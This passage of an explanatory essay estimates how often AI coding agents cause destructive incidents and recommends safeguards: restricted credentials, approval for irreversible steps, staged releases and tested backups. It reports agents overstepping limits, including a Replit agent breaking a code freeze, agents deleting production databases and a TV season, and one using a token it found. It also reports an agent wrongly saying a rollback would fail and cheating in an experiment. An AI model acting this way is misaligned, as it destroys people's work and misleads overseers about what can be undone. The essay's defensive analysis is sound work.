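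Incident reports show that an error can happen but not how often, because few people write about runs in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That would be about one case in 5,300 tasks if agents had completed a million tasks in that time, or one in 5.3 million if they had completed a billion. Cyera sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to look for such cases.

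Surveys include organisations that had no incident, but they don't count runs either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and it covered companies with complex, critical software, where mistakes are likely to be costly.

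A very low error rate could produce that 81%. Suppose each company deploys 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each change has the same independent probability p of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.81,

which gives a p of about 0.017%, or one change in 6,000. With 1,000 changes per company, it would be about one in 600. The survey result fits either rate, and a large company that used only human programmers might also have at least one incident in six months.

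Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Settling the dispute over which outages to blame on AI wouldn't show whether the tools made Amazon's systems less reliable. That would require incident rates for comparable changes made with and without AI.

### Measures that limit the loss

A firm doesn't need to know an agent's exact error rate to reduce the harm from its errors. A simple model of the expected yearly loss is

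expected loss = N × e × r × L,

where N is the number of tasks, e the chance of a destructive error on each, r the chance that such an error reaches a live system and L the average loss when it does. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, makes a destructive error in 0.1% of them, and 20% of those errors reach a live system and cost $50,000 each. That is ten errors, two of which do damage, for a loss of $100,000. A model that makes half as many errors cuts the loss to $50,000. Restricted credentials that lower r to 2% cut it to $10,000, and so do backups that lower L to $5,000. Both together cut it to $1,000, with the original model.

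Microsoft recommends that a firm use benchmarks to rule out weak models, then compare the rest on five to ten typical tasks in its own set-up. The firm should compare correctness, cost and consistency over repeated runs, and repeat the trial when the model or the scaffold changes. The Epic study supports this approach, since a test on local patients showed problems that were not apparent from the developer's figure. So does Toloka's comparison on private workflows, in which newer models did worse despite better public scores.

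Ten tasks are enough to show that a model can't handle a firm's internal software, but too few to choose between similar models. If two models each succeed about 80% of the time, the margin of error for the difference is around 35 percentage points. Ten tasks also give little information about the risk of disaster, because even after ten runs without one, the upper 95% confidence limit on the disaster rate is 26%. A firm can learn more from a small trial by running it in an isolated copy of its systems and including conditions that have caused trouble elsewhere, such as a credential that fails or an access token with broad permissions left in a file.

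In a staged release, a firm sends a change to a small share of its customers first and watches for problems before continuing. If Amazon had limited the faulty delivery times of 2 March to 1% of customers, it might have lost about 1,200 orders instead of 120,000. This assumes that losses rise in proportion to the number of customers affected and that someone would have noticed the fault in the small group. Staged release helps less with a deletion, which can destroy everything in one step.

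Restricted credentials protect a database more dependably than written rules do, because an agent can't delete it with a token that lacks permission. The PocketOS deletion is good evidence for this, since it depended on the token's excess permissions. Written rules failed when the Replit agent violated a freeze, and strict instructions reduced cheating in Kouremetis's experiment but didn't eliminate it. Crane therefore wants hosting companies to enforce limits in their own systems, where an agent can't ignore them.

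Restrictions also have to cover any credentials an agent can find. PocketOS never gave the agent the token, so limiting only the credentials the company supplied wouldn't have helped.

**Approval for irreversible actions.** Replit and Amazon both strengthened human control after their incidents, which shows they thought it had been too weak. Their statements don't give incident rates from before and after the changes, so it's unclear how well the changes worked. Approval is also easy to weaken in practice. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon says the engineer in the December incident had broader permissions than expected.

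A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, for example by typing "delete". Where possible, a firm can make the action reversible instead. Railway's 48-hour delay does this without requiring anyone to judge the request in advance.

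Recovery often depended on having a second copy of the data. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept a copy offsite, and Lemkin got his back through a rollback that the agent had said wouldn't work. The developer whose database Claude Opus 5 destroyed recovered only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air.

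A backup needs to be out of reach of the credentials that can delete the original, and someone has to practise restoring it. Crane learned that his latest usable backup was three months old only after the agent had deleted everything newer. A test restore on a separate machine would have shown him this before the agent deleted the live database.
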